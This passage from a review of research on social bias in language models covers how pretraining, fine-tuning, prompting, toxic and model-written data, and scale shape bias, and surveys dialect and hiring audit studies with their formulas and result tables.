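Only a few of the 32 biases, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, are closely related to discrimination. Olmo and T5 also differ in design, which could explain part of the apparent effect of pretraining text.

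The experiment also shows that a bias can originate in pretraining but become visible only after instruction tuning. One of the biases is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is logically valid. In one test, the original Olmo model scored 0.00 before instruction tuning and 0.53 afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. Itzhak and colleagues interpret such changes as tuning bringing out tendencies already latent in the model. A company would have missed this bias if it had tested only the pretrained model, and might have blamed the instructions if it had tested only the finished product.

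### Models adapted to a single task

Before general-purpose assistants became common, developers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model, training it further on a smaller dataset for one task, such as sorting biographies by occupation. This raised the question of whether to correct the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reported that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning it on a new task could also make it less biased on that task. The researchers first trained a model to perform one or more tasks with less bias. They then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on a new task without further bias correction. They tested this on four tasks, including hate speech detection and occupation prediction.

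Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) were more doubtful. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, they found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not improve its behaviour after fine-tuning, and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully was more promising. This makes sense for a narrow task. If nearly all the biographies labelled "surgeon" are of men, treating "she" as evidence against that label reduces the model's training error, however balanced its pretraining was.

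Pretraining still mattered. Steed and colleagues also found that once a model had been pretrained, simply changing how often certain words occurred together in the fine-tuning data was ineffective. A developer who balances the pronouns in a few thousand biographies is working against associations learned from billions of words.

Most people now adapt a model by writing a prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. More of the original bias should therefore remain, and *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, found that it does. The correlation between a model's bias before and after prompting was at least 0.94 for gender in a test of what pronouns refer to. In question answering, it was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. A strong correlation means that the more biased models stayed the more biased ones, but it would also be strong if a prompt reduced bias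 by the same proportion in every model. The researchers tried several prompts intended to reduce bias, and none worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

These experiments suggest that the dispute over pretraining and post-training is partly about how models are adapted. Pretraining creates associations that are hard to remove. How much they affect a particular output depends on how the developer then adapts the model, and fine-tuning on new labels creates more opportunity for new biases than prompting does.

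### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that removing toxic text may not make a model less harmful once post-training is taken into account, contrary to what the theory suggests. They trained versions of Olmo 1B on a fixed amount of text from C4, the filtered web collection, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the total. They trained two models for each mixture and used Perspective API to rate the toxicity of their output.

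Before any correction, models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic output, as expected. After several kinds of correction, they produced less. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on 10% 4chan text, using prompts from the ToxiGen dataset. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100.

| Correction | C4 only | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
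| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separated toxic text from other text, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The difficulty is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions for, so some of them overlap. If *v* is the direction for toxicity and *w* the direction for another concept, both of length 1, then a push of size *a* along *v* also moves the model by

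*a* × (*v* · *w*)

along *w*. With an overlap of 0.8, a push of 10 moves the other concept by 8. With an overlap of 0.2, it moves it by only 2. In a toy model, Li and colleagues found that concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and that adding examples reduced the overlap. This could explain why the model that had seen more abuse was easier to steer away from it. Simple classifiers could also detect toxicity somewhat more accurately from the activations of the model trained with 4chan text.

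Strong steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for the model trained on 4chan. With steering, the benefit of extra toxic text also faded above 10%. The filtered data would still be safer for developers who don't correct their models or who release them for others to modify.

The result concerns toxicity, which is only loosely related to discrimination. A model can write politely and still rate one group's job applications lower, and Perspective API's ratings are themselves biased. The 4chan posts differed from C4 in style as well as toxicity, so another kind of informal text might have had some of the same effect. Even so, the experiment gives developers another reason to be cautious about removing every page that contains abuse, since this may make a model less able to recognise abuse.

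### Training on text written by models

Developers increasingly use other models to write training text, especially for languages with few web pages. This could pass on those models' biases, the feedback that Bender and colleagues feared. It could also reduce bias if those models have learned to avoid openly prejudiced language.

Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, used several models to produce 540 billion tokens of text in ten Indian languages. Much of it consisted of web pages rewritten as textbook entries, blog posts, stories and other kinds of writing. To measure stereotypes in the Hindi text, they represented words as lists of numbers, much as Guilbeault and colleagues did, and compared how close two groups of words, such as Hindu and Muslim terms, were to positive and negative words. The result is an effect size,

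(average association for group A − average association for group B) ÷ standard deviation,

where 0 means no difference, and Manoj and colleagues treat values above 1 as strong stereotyping.

The model-written text contained a lot of bias. The effect size for gender was 1.58 in stories, and for religion it was 1.73 in how-to articles. For caste, it ranged from 0.56 to 1.09, depending on the kind of writing. In at least one case, the model-written text was less biased than the original web pages: the effect size for religion was 1.14 in the Hindi textbook entries, compared with 1.43 in the pages used to produce them.

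So one round of rewriting does not necessarily make a bias worse, although Taori and Hashimoto analyzed many rounds. Some of the improvement may come from the textbook style, since textbooks are usually less hostile than web pages, whoever writes them.

Manoj and colleagues tried to reduce the religious bias further by replacing about 20 stereotyped passages for each religious term with passages that reversed the stereotype, linking Islam with positive qualities and Hinduism with negative ones. The effect size fell only from 1.34 to 1.29. More replacements might lower it more, but only by adding prejudice against Hindus, and the average could reach zero while the text still contained a great deal of prejudice against both groups.

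They also trained 1-billion-parameter models on either web text or the model-written text. The two kinds of text gave similar results on most tests of ability. They did not report the models' bias, so the experiment does not show whether a model trained on the rewritten textbook entries would have weaker religious stereotypes than one trained on the original pages.

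## Comparisons of small and large models and datasets

Bender and colleagues warned that a bigger dataset is not necessarily more representative, and some researchers have gone further and argued that bias grows with scale. Testing either claim requires comparing small datasets or models with large ones. Most studies use datasets or models that developers have already released, which usually differ in more than size.

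The effects of data scale and model scale also need to be assessed separately. A larger dataset could contain more abuse, or more writing by groups that a smaller one barely covered. More parameters could help a model learn stereotypes in finer detail, or help it detect when a question gives no grounds for choosing between two people.

### Hateful captions in two image datasets

The best-known evidence on data scale comes from datasets of captioned images. LAION, a nonprofit, collected web images from Common Crawl along with the short descriptions in the pages' code. LAION-400M contains about 400 million image-text pairs, and LAION-2B-en contains about 2 billion with English captions. Both datasets date from before 2025. The models in these studies match images with text rather than generate text, so they provide only indirect evidence about language models.

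*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. A classifier estimated how likely each caption was to be hateful, aggressive or targeted at particular people, and the paper counted captions for which any of the three probabilities exceeded 50%. These made up 0.298% of the sample from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of the sample from the larger one, a relative increase of 15%, or about one extra caption in every 2,200. The paper gives a more cautious 12%, which compares the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the margin for the larger one.

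With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but dataset size may not have caused it. LAION used software to score how well each caption matched its picture, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3 for the smaller dataset and 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues give the looser filter as a possible explanation, and also suspect that LAION drew more heavily on poor parts of Common Crawl for the larger dataset. A dataset of 400 million pairs with the looser filter might have contained just as much hate. But a developer who needs five times as much data may have to loosen the filter to get it, in which case scale would reduce quality indirectly.

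The comparison also shows that auditing a sample can underestimate hateful content, because hateful captions were more common in the larger dataset. An auditor extrapolating from the smaller dataset would have predicted at most 7.1 million hateful captions in the larger one, but the researchers estimated at least 7.9 million from the larger dataset itself.

### What more data did to the labelling of faces

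An earlier version of this work, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), reported that models' racist classifications also became worse as datasets grew. The Mozilla Foundation (2023), where Birhane was a fellow, publicised the result, quoting her as saying that scale "only degrades the datasets further". A follow-up with more models had less consistent results.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested 14 released models on photographs of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. Each model scored how well each photograph matched eight descriptions. One was "a photo of a human being", and the others used labels such as "gorilla", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows the percentage of men for whom "criminal" was the best match in a model with 151 million parameters and one with 428 million.

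| | Smaller model, 400M pairs | Smaller model, 2B pairs | Larger model, 400M pairs | Larger model, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99.5 | 79.6 | 12.4 | 77.4 |
| Latino men | 98.1 | 51.0 | 1.9 | 71.2 |
| White men | 89.2 | 33.3 | 8.1 | 61.3 |
| Asian men | 88.9 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 28.8 |

With more data, the larger model applied the label more often, by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men, while the smaller model applied it less often, by 20 and 47 points. Discrimination depends on the difference between groups, and the gap between Black and white men widened in both models, even though the smaller one applied the label less often. The gap grew from 4 to 16 points in the larger model and from 10 to 46 in the smaller one, where the label had at first been so common that there was little room for a gap. In a third model, about the size of the smaller one, the gap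 narrowed slightly, from 26 points to 23.

The choice of labels also accounts for much of the increase in the larger model. Almost all the Black men it newly labelled "criminal" seem to have come from another insulting category, "suspicious person", which fell by 65 points, while "human being" rose by only one point. For white women, however, "human being" fell by 56 points.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, or a synonym for "human being", could reverse the results. They also had no control over how the models were trained. According to the names of the released files, the larger model processed about 13 billion examples when trained on the smaller dataset (32 passes through the data) and about 32 billion when trained on the larger one. The length of training therefore changed along with the amount of data.

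Other tests had broadly similar results. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a comparison in which switching from the smaller LAION dataset to the larger one doubled gender skew and significantly increased race skew. The comparison involves the same two datasets, so the looser filter could again be responsible. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* that the size of a model's dataset predicted how closely its biased impressions of faces resembled people's. This would make sense if more data helps a model match what people write, including their prejudices.

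Yahia and colleagues found that the stereotype scores of the language model Olmo 2 1B levelled off early in pretraining, so most of the text added little measurable bias. This suggests that the kind of text a developer adds matters more than the amount, at least once a model has been trained on a few hundred billion tokens.

### Overt and covert bias in the Llama models

*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that covert and overt bias moved in opposite directions as model size increased. The study tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters that had been through pretraining only. To measure covert bias, the researchers gave a model a sentence with two blanks, one linked to a word about careers and the other to a word about family. The model filled the blanks from a shuffled list of five male and five female names. The researchers counted the answer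 as a stereotype only if it paired a man's name with the career and a woman's with the family. To measure overt bias, they replaced the blanks with words such as "men" and "women" and asked whether the model agreed with the statement.

Overt bias fell and covert bias rose as the models and their training data grew. The 405-billion-parameter model agreed with only 3% of the stereotyped statements, but when it filled in blanks, it used the stereotype about 72% of the time.

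Some of this may simply be growing competence. A model that picked two of the ten names at random would produce the stereotype with a probability of

5/10 × 5/9 = 28%.

A model that understood that the sentence called for a contrast, and always picked one man and one woman in random order, would score 50%. The covert score can therefore rise by 22 points without any increase in prejudice. In the overt test, two of the five answers count as agreement, so a model that answered at random would score 40%. Its score would fall once it understood the question and disagreed. The 405-billion-parameter model's 72% is well above what either kind of guessing would produce, so it does favour stereotypes, but the slope of the trend exaggerates the increase in bias.

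The models also differed in their training data. The three Llama 2 models ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and were all trained on 2 trillion tokens, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of model size. The 405-billion-parameter model comes from a later generation and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Comparing it with a Llama 2 model cannot separate the effects of more parameters, more text and different text.

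Finished assistants did not follow the same pattern. The table averages the scores that Zhao and colleagues report for six kinds of stereotype in two assistants from the same company.

| | Overt bias | Covert bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Here the larger model was worse on both measures. Its overt score on stereotypes about gender and occupations was 0.53, so the near-zero figure for the pretrained model does not apply to the assistant people use. Post-training could explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained two small models to prefer harmless answers, overt bias fell, almost to zero in one of them, while covert bias stayed in roughly the same range. A large assistant may therefore show little overt bias because of its training, regardless of its size.

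### Separate questions and forced choices

How a researcher asks a question can matter more than which model answers it. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) put questions to 19 open models in two formats. In one example, a school is hiring a mathematics teacher. The first format uses separate conversations to ask a model whether the school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James. The second makes the model choose between them.

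Their measure, the *parity gap*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for equal treatment. For separate questions it is

(share of "yes" for Mary − share of "yes" for James) ÷ (sum of the two shares).

For a forced choice, the gap is the share of answers that pick Mary minus the share that pick James, averaged over both orders of the names. Suppose a model answers each question 25 times. When asked about each person separately, it says yes to Mary 24 times and to James 22 times, so the gap is (0.96 − 0.88) ÷ (0.96 + 0.88) ≈ 0.04. When forced to choose, it picks Mary in 40 of 50 answers (25 for each order of the names), so the gap is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

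The same slight preference could produce both numbers. A model that rates both candidates as suitable can recommend both, but if it must choose one, even a weak preference may decide nearly every case. The larger gap therefore does not prove that the model is more biased, though it does show what could happen when an employer uses the model to choose between similar applicants.

The table gives the gender gap for Llama 3.1 70B on the study's five main benchmarks. "With reasoning" means the researchers told the model to reason step by step before answering.

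| Benchmark and task | Separate questions, with reasoning | Forced choice, with reasoning | Forced choice, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: say whether a sentence is odd, or which is odder | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| RedditBias: the same task, with sentences from Reddit | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| BBQ: answer a question that the story does not settle | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| DiscrimEvalGen: decide who should get a benefit | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
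| DecodingTrust: guess who wrote a toxic sentence | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

Some of these gaps disadvantage men. Models favoured women when deciding who should get a benefit, and overwhelmingly attributed toxic sentences to men. This is still unequal treatment, but the stereotypes that usually disadvantage women would not explain why models preferred to give them benefits. Post-training might explain it, since it also made women over-represented in the first Olmo model's descriptions of workers.

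Another objection to the first two benchmarks is that a model may rate a sentence about a female astrophysicist as unlikely only because most astrophysicists are men, which need not mean that it treats women worse. A stereotyped answer in BBQ, by contrast, is an unsupported claim about the people in the story.

Reasoning step by step widened the gap in forced choices but had little effect on most separate questions. When Marcuzzi and colleagues tried 54 wordings of their instructions on three of the models, reasoning also made the preferences more consistent. They suggest that a model may use its reasoning to justify a preference it already has. These findings matter because companies often promote reasoning as a way to get more careful answers.

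Without reasoning, models had to answer within five tokens, and some may have defaulted to one letter, as the Olmo 2 models did on BBQ. This could explain part of the effect, because choosing the same letter every time would bring the gap to zero when averaged over both orders of the names.

The difference between the formats almost disappeared when the text contained enough information to settle the answer. Forced choices are therefore riskiest when a model has little evidence, or when the candidates are too similar for the evidence to distinguish them.

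### Whether forced-choice bias grows with size

To test the effect of size, Marcuzzi and colleagues used 12 models from families with at least two sizes. For gender, the forced-choice gap grew with the number of parameters on three of the five benchmarks, with correlations of 0.69 for StereoSet, 0.71 for RedditBias and 0.82 for DiscrimEvalGen. The correlations for BBQ (0.20) and toxic sentences (0.33) were not statistically significant. With separate questions, only StereoSet had a significant correlation for gender. The researchers suggest that larger models can memorise more stereotypes and are better at the kind of reasoning that widened the gap.

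These correlations are less alarming than they look. Two of the three come from the benchmarks about unusual sentences, where a larger model may just be better at predicting what people find unusual. The strongest correlation is with a preference for women. The two largest of the 12 models, both with 70 billion parameters, are based on Llama. On DiscrimEvalGen they had gaps of 0.77 and 0.50, while the models with 27 to 33 billion parameters ranged from 0.10 to 0.31. With so few models, something particular to Llama could account for much of the correlation. However, Marcuzzi and colleagues report that larger models usually had wider gaps than smaller ones from the same family. This is better evidence of an effect of size, because models in the same family are more alike in other ways.

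The full set of 19 models includes some that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion for each. When the researchers counted all the parameters, the correlation with model size on DiscrimEvalGen fell from 0.82 to 0.34 and was no longer significant. When they counted only the parameters in use, it was 0.84.

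### When refusing to answer counts as fairness

Other recent comparisons found no simple relationship between model size and bias. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026), Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker tested three families of small models on BBQ. Accuracy rose with size in all three, for example from 49% to 89% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, but bias did not steadily rise or fall. In *CoBia* (2025), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and Diesner found no clear link between size and bias in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model did best, but they could not identify why. In *Edu-MMBias* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues likewise report that bias does not change linearly with size in newer models that process both images and text.

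One reason for the disagreement is that many tests, including BBQ, accept "unknown" as an answer. A model that learns to give that answer more often will usually seem less biased, even if it has become less useful and its preferences have not changed.

Paxton and colleagues compressed models by storing their parameters less precisely, which leaves the number of parameters the same. Bias fell in 26 of the 50 compressed versions, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In the most extreme case, the share of biased answers fell by 15 points and the share of these unnecessary "unknown" answers rose by 16. One question described a truck driver paying with a food-benefits card and another paying with an exclusive credit card, and asked who had the exclusive card. The original model named the wrong driver, and the compressed one answered that it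 could not tell.

They also removed the "unknown" option from questions to which a model had given that answer. As Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got larger, they more often gave the anti-stereotyped answer to unflattering questions and the stereotyped answer to the other questions. In the earlier story about booking a ride, a model following this pattern would name the grandson both when asked who was uncomfortable with the phone and when asked who was comfortable with it. A single score combining the two kinds of question could hide this pattern, because the changes would partly cancel out.

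Marcuzzi and colleagues tried the reverse, adding the option "prefer not to answer" to their forced choices. On DiscrimEvalGen, Llama 3.1 70B chose it 92% of the time. Among the remaining answers, the gap fell from 0.77 to 0.33. If refusals count as fair, the model looks almost unbiased, but an employer who keeps only the definite answers would still get a list that favours women. Telling the model to answer at random also helped little, leaving a gap of 0.72.

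The evidence so far supports the theory's weaker claim about scale, that size alone does not make a model fair, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that bias grows with size. A larger model may do better on overt statements and worse on forced choices, and post-training can change either result.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The LAION comparison leaves open whether the amount of data or its quality is responsible for the bias. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to train models for the purpose. They could start with a large collection of raw text and make a small and a large dataset with a strict filter, then another small and large dataset with a looser one. The amount of data would be responsible if bias rose between the two strictly filtered datasets, and quality would be responsible if bias rose only when the filter changed. All the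 models should process the same number of tokens, so that those with more data don't also train for longer. The models with small datasets would then process each document several times, so researchers would also need to train a few models for less time to check whether the repetition mattered.

Training models of three sizes on each dataset, with five random seeds, would take

4 × 3 × 5 = 60 runs.

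If the results varied as much between seeds as CrowS-Pairs scores did across the ten Pythia models, averaging over five seeds would cut the standard error of a difference from 1.7 points to 0.8. The researchers would then give every model the same post-training and test it before and after.

Each test should present the same people and situations both as separate questions and as forced choices, with and without reasoning, and with and without the option to decline. Refusals should have their own column in the results. Some questions should have a clear answer in the text, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

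The Pythia models already cover part of this design, because all the sizes were trained on the same text in the same order. In the disease study by Chen and colleagues, adding parameters alone did not correct these models' errors. But the Pythia models have at most 12 billion parameters and no post-training, and some effects may appear only in much larger assistants. Only a few companies could afford to repeat the experiment at that size, and those companies disclose the least about their training data.

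## Tests of model decisions with matched cases

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In the best-known experiment, from 2004, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) recount in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. Researchers now run the same kind of test on language models. It is cheaper, since a model can be run on the same application thousands of times, and it works on models whose inner workings are secret because it needs only their inputs and outputs.

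Such a test can show that the name changed the decision, but not why. The model might have learned a stereotype from web text or a preference in post-training, or it might have treated the name as a sign of social class instead of race. The result also applies only to the prompt the researchers used. An employer's software may use different instructions, supply more information or apply a different cut-off.

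### One statement in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) changed the dialect of a statement instead of a name. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge recordings of speakers in different dialects or languages. They paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to each adjective in a list.

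An adjective's score is the average, over all the pairs, of

log [P(adjective | African American English) ÷ P(adjective | standard English)].

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after one version and 0.2% after the other. That pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average.

The study tested five models or model families, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English were mostly negative, including "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". These adjectives were closer to the stereotypes about Black people that American students reported in 1933 than to those reported in later surveys. When matching speakers with occupations, the models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English.

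The researchers also set up hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant that had nothing to do with the crime. The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who spoke African American English and 62.1% of those who spoke standard English. When sentencing defendants convicted of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. Dialect therefore affected the decisions, but without relevant evidence, even a weak preference can settle a forced choice, as Marcuzzi and colleagues found with job candidates. A model given a full case file might rely on dialect much less.

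The newer models gave mostly positive descriptions when asked directly about Black people. Larger models showed less overt bias but no less covert bias, even though they processed the dialect better. Training on human feedback also reduced overt bias but not covert bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that the gap between overt and covert bias was especially pronounced in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These results fit the theory's sixth prediction, that models would still make unequal decisions even when their answers to direct questions were unobjectionable.

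One possible reason is that the people who rate answers in post-training notice insults but have no chance to penalise a dialect stereotype that is never stated. The rating process may also be biased against the dialect itself. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research showing that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, often ranked texts in African American English too low and had about 4% lower accuracy on them on average. The dialect is also rare in training text, so a model has little chance to learn that people in every kind of job use it.

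### Newer dialect tests

The pattern in the 2024 study has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. The models rated texts in both dialects, and the table shows how many gave African American English the worse rating.

| Rating | Models with a worse rating | Statistically significant |
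|---|---|---|
| Less professional in tone | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Less educated speaker | 19 of 19 | 19 |
| Less hireable | 19 of 19 | 14 |
| Less intelligent | 16 of 19 | 11 |

Some of the gap in professional tone could arise because the models, like many employers, equate professional writing with standard English, but this would not justify a lower rating for intelligence. The models were also less consistent when names, rather than dialect, signalled race, so an audit that only swaps names could miss most of the problem.

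These ratings matter outside hiring because researchers and companies now use language models to label large amounts of text. Eighteen of the 19 models rated African American English as more toxic. If a developer trained a toxicity filter on such labels, the filter would remove more of the dialect from the next model's training data. The first model's covert bias could then leave the dialect under-represented in the next model.

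*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of paired tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Models showed more dialect bias when they rated both versions of a tweet together than when they rated each one separately. Marcuzzi and colleagues found the same difference between forced choices and separate questions. An employer who asks a model to rank cover letters may therefore get more dialect bias than one who has it score each letter separately.

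The pattern differs in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested seven regional dialects, including Bavarian. Every model associated dialect speakers with negative traits and treated them worse in decisions. But naming the dialect increased the bias more than writing in it did, the opposite of the American result. Developers have put much effort into stopping models from insulting Black Americans and probably much less into preventing insults to Bavarians. If so, low overt bias results from training aimed at particular groups, and models may still be openly prejudiced about groups that developers have not considered.

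### Résumés that models write and score

Language models now write résumés for applicants and read them for employers. *Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, examined gender at both stages. The researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés, 60 per model for each of 98 American occupations. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek 3.2, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*. The researchers assigned each applicant's gender at random, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). They then had models score the candidates and suggest salaries.

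The résumés the model wrote for women more often emphasised friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a classifier to guess the gender each résumé was written for. It was right 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. An employer who removes applicants' names would therefore leave many signs of gender in the text.

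Averaged over all occupations, men and women got almost the same scores. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold at most 10% of the jobs, and higher by about as much where they hold more than 80%. The management researcher Carlos Carrasco Farré therefore recommends auditing hiring models one occupation at a time (SMC España, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades*, 2026).

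In the study's simulation of a first screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass than men. Whether such a gap fails the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the screening is. If half of the men pass, the ratio is

45.2 ÷ 50 = 0.90,

which is above the threshold. If only a fifth of them pass, the same gap gives 15.2 ÷ 20 = 0.76, which is below it.

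The researchers separated two causes of the gap. When they changed only the stated gender on a résumé, the scores changed, so some of the bias arose in the evaluation. The wording that models had chosen for men and women also affected the scores. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged both when a model writes her résumé and when a model scores it.

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the salary that women were advised to ask for was also 1.6% lower on average, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with the largest pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) covers a Harvard and MIT study with 86,000 responses, which likewise found that salary advice for the same candidate depended on gender. Deployment opacity hides this bias from applicants, because each sees only one figure and has nothing to compare it with.

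The obvious remedies did not work well. Giving the models more detail about education and experience made the résumés more alike, but the evaluation remained biased. Asking for gender neutrality changed almost nothing. Asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% regardless of occupation, many times the gap it was meant to close.

The results also depended on how the researchers signalled gender. When they used names instead of stating it, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 suggested higher ones. All the tests were in English and concerned the American labour market.

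### Why hiring tests disagree

Other recent studies found biases in different directions, partly because the bias varied by occupation. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested a model with more than 14,000 synthetic CVs representative of the Mexican labour market, changing only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs for truck driving jobs scored higher when presented as men's, while men's CVs for nursing or primary school teaching jobs scored higher when presented as women's. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found a similar pattern with 332,044 real job advertisements and several mid-sized open models. Women were less likely to get a callback in male-dominated occupations and more likely in female-dominated ones. Most of these models also favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs.

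In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) found the opposite overall result. He gave 22 leading models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. All 22 models chose the CV with the female name more often. They did so in 56.9% of 30,800 decisions across 70 professions, according to kickresume's *Optimize your gender for ChatGPT*. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had models rate applicants and found that the ratings slightly favoured women and non-white candidates.

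Model decisions can also depend on the combination of race and gender. Kitahara and Yamaguchi summarise an experiment with more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models gave Black women higher scores and Black men lower ones. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) presents the same work, which covered five models. An audit of race alone might have averaged the two effects and found little bias. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* also found that Black men fared worst, in a simulation where software ranked résumés by how well they matched a job description. In that simulation, White-associated names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons.

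The last result may differ so much from Rozado's because the studies tested different kinds of software. The ranking systems turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are. They do not answer questions, so the post-training that discourages chat assistants from making prejudiced statements is largely irrelevant to them. But the studies also used different names, résumés and occupations, and nobody has varied all of these in one experiment.

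The job advertisement can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied it instead of the applicant, using six small open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the recommendation scores of female candidates, and words such as "supportive" partly reversed this. The job titles also changed, for example from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator", so the main comparison also reflects differences between occupations. In the race comparison, the titles stayed the same, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-white candidates compared with advertisements that emphasised equal opportunity.

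The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI decisions about people* found that listing a candidate earlier or later could also sway a model's choice. For example, a model with no gender preference might pick the first candidate 60% of the time. If an employer's software sorted candidates by a field that happened to always put men first, the employer would hire more men. Researchers test both orders to avoid mistaking this effect for a gender preference, but an employer usually runs the software once.

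The Manhattan Institute suggests that masking demographic information can help, but other signs of group membership may remain in the text. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés with added hints about ethnicity and gender, drawn from common stereotypes in Singapore. The models compared each altered résumé with a neutral one that had the same qualifications. A fair model should choose each one half the time, and the study reports bias from these subtle markers. However, an added hobby or activity could make any résumé look fuller, so differences between groups are better evidence of discrimination than one group's departure from 50%.

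### What post-training does to hiring decisions

Gaebler and colleagues suspected that post-training had caused the preference for women and non-white candidates, but they didn't have the models' pretrained versions. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested this idea by comparing ten open post-trained models with their pretrained versions. They tested 29 models in all, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

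They used official labour statistics to invent 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations. Each candidate's résumé came in eight versions, with a short block of text that stated gender, race (white or Black) and whether the person had a disability. A model then chose between two candidates, 70,800 times in all. Unlike in a simple matched-case test, the two candidates differed in qualifications as well as group. The researchers therefore used a regression to separate the effects:

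log [P(choose A) ÷ P(choose B)] = *β* × (difference in group) + *δ* × (difference in qualifications) + *λ* × (difference in position).

In the full equation, each group and each qualification has its own weight. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so better qualifications in one group cannot explain the results.

All 20 post-trained models favoured women over equally qualified men, and all but two favoured Black candidates over white ones. On average they chose women 13% more often and Black candidates 8% more often, but disabled candidates 6% less often. A white man without a disability therefore loses some jobs he would have won without the labels, and a disabled woman loses some to equally qualified women who report no disability.

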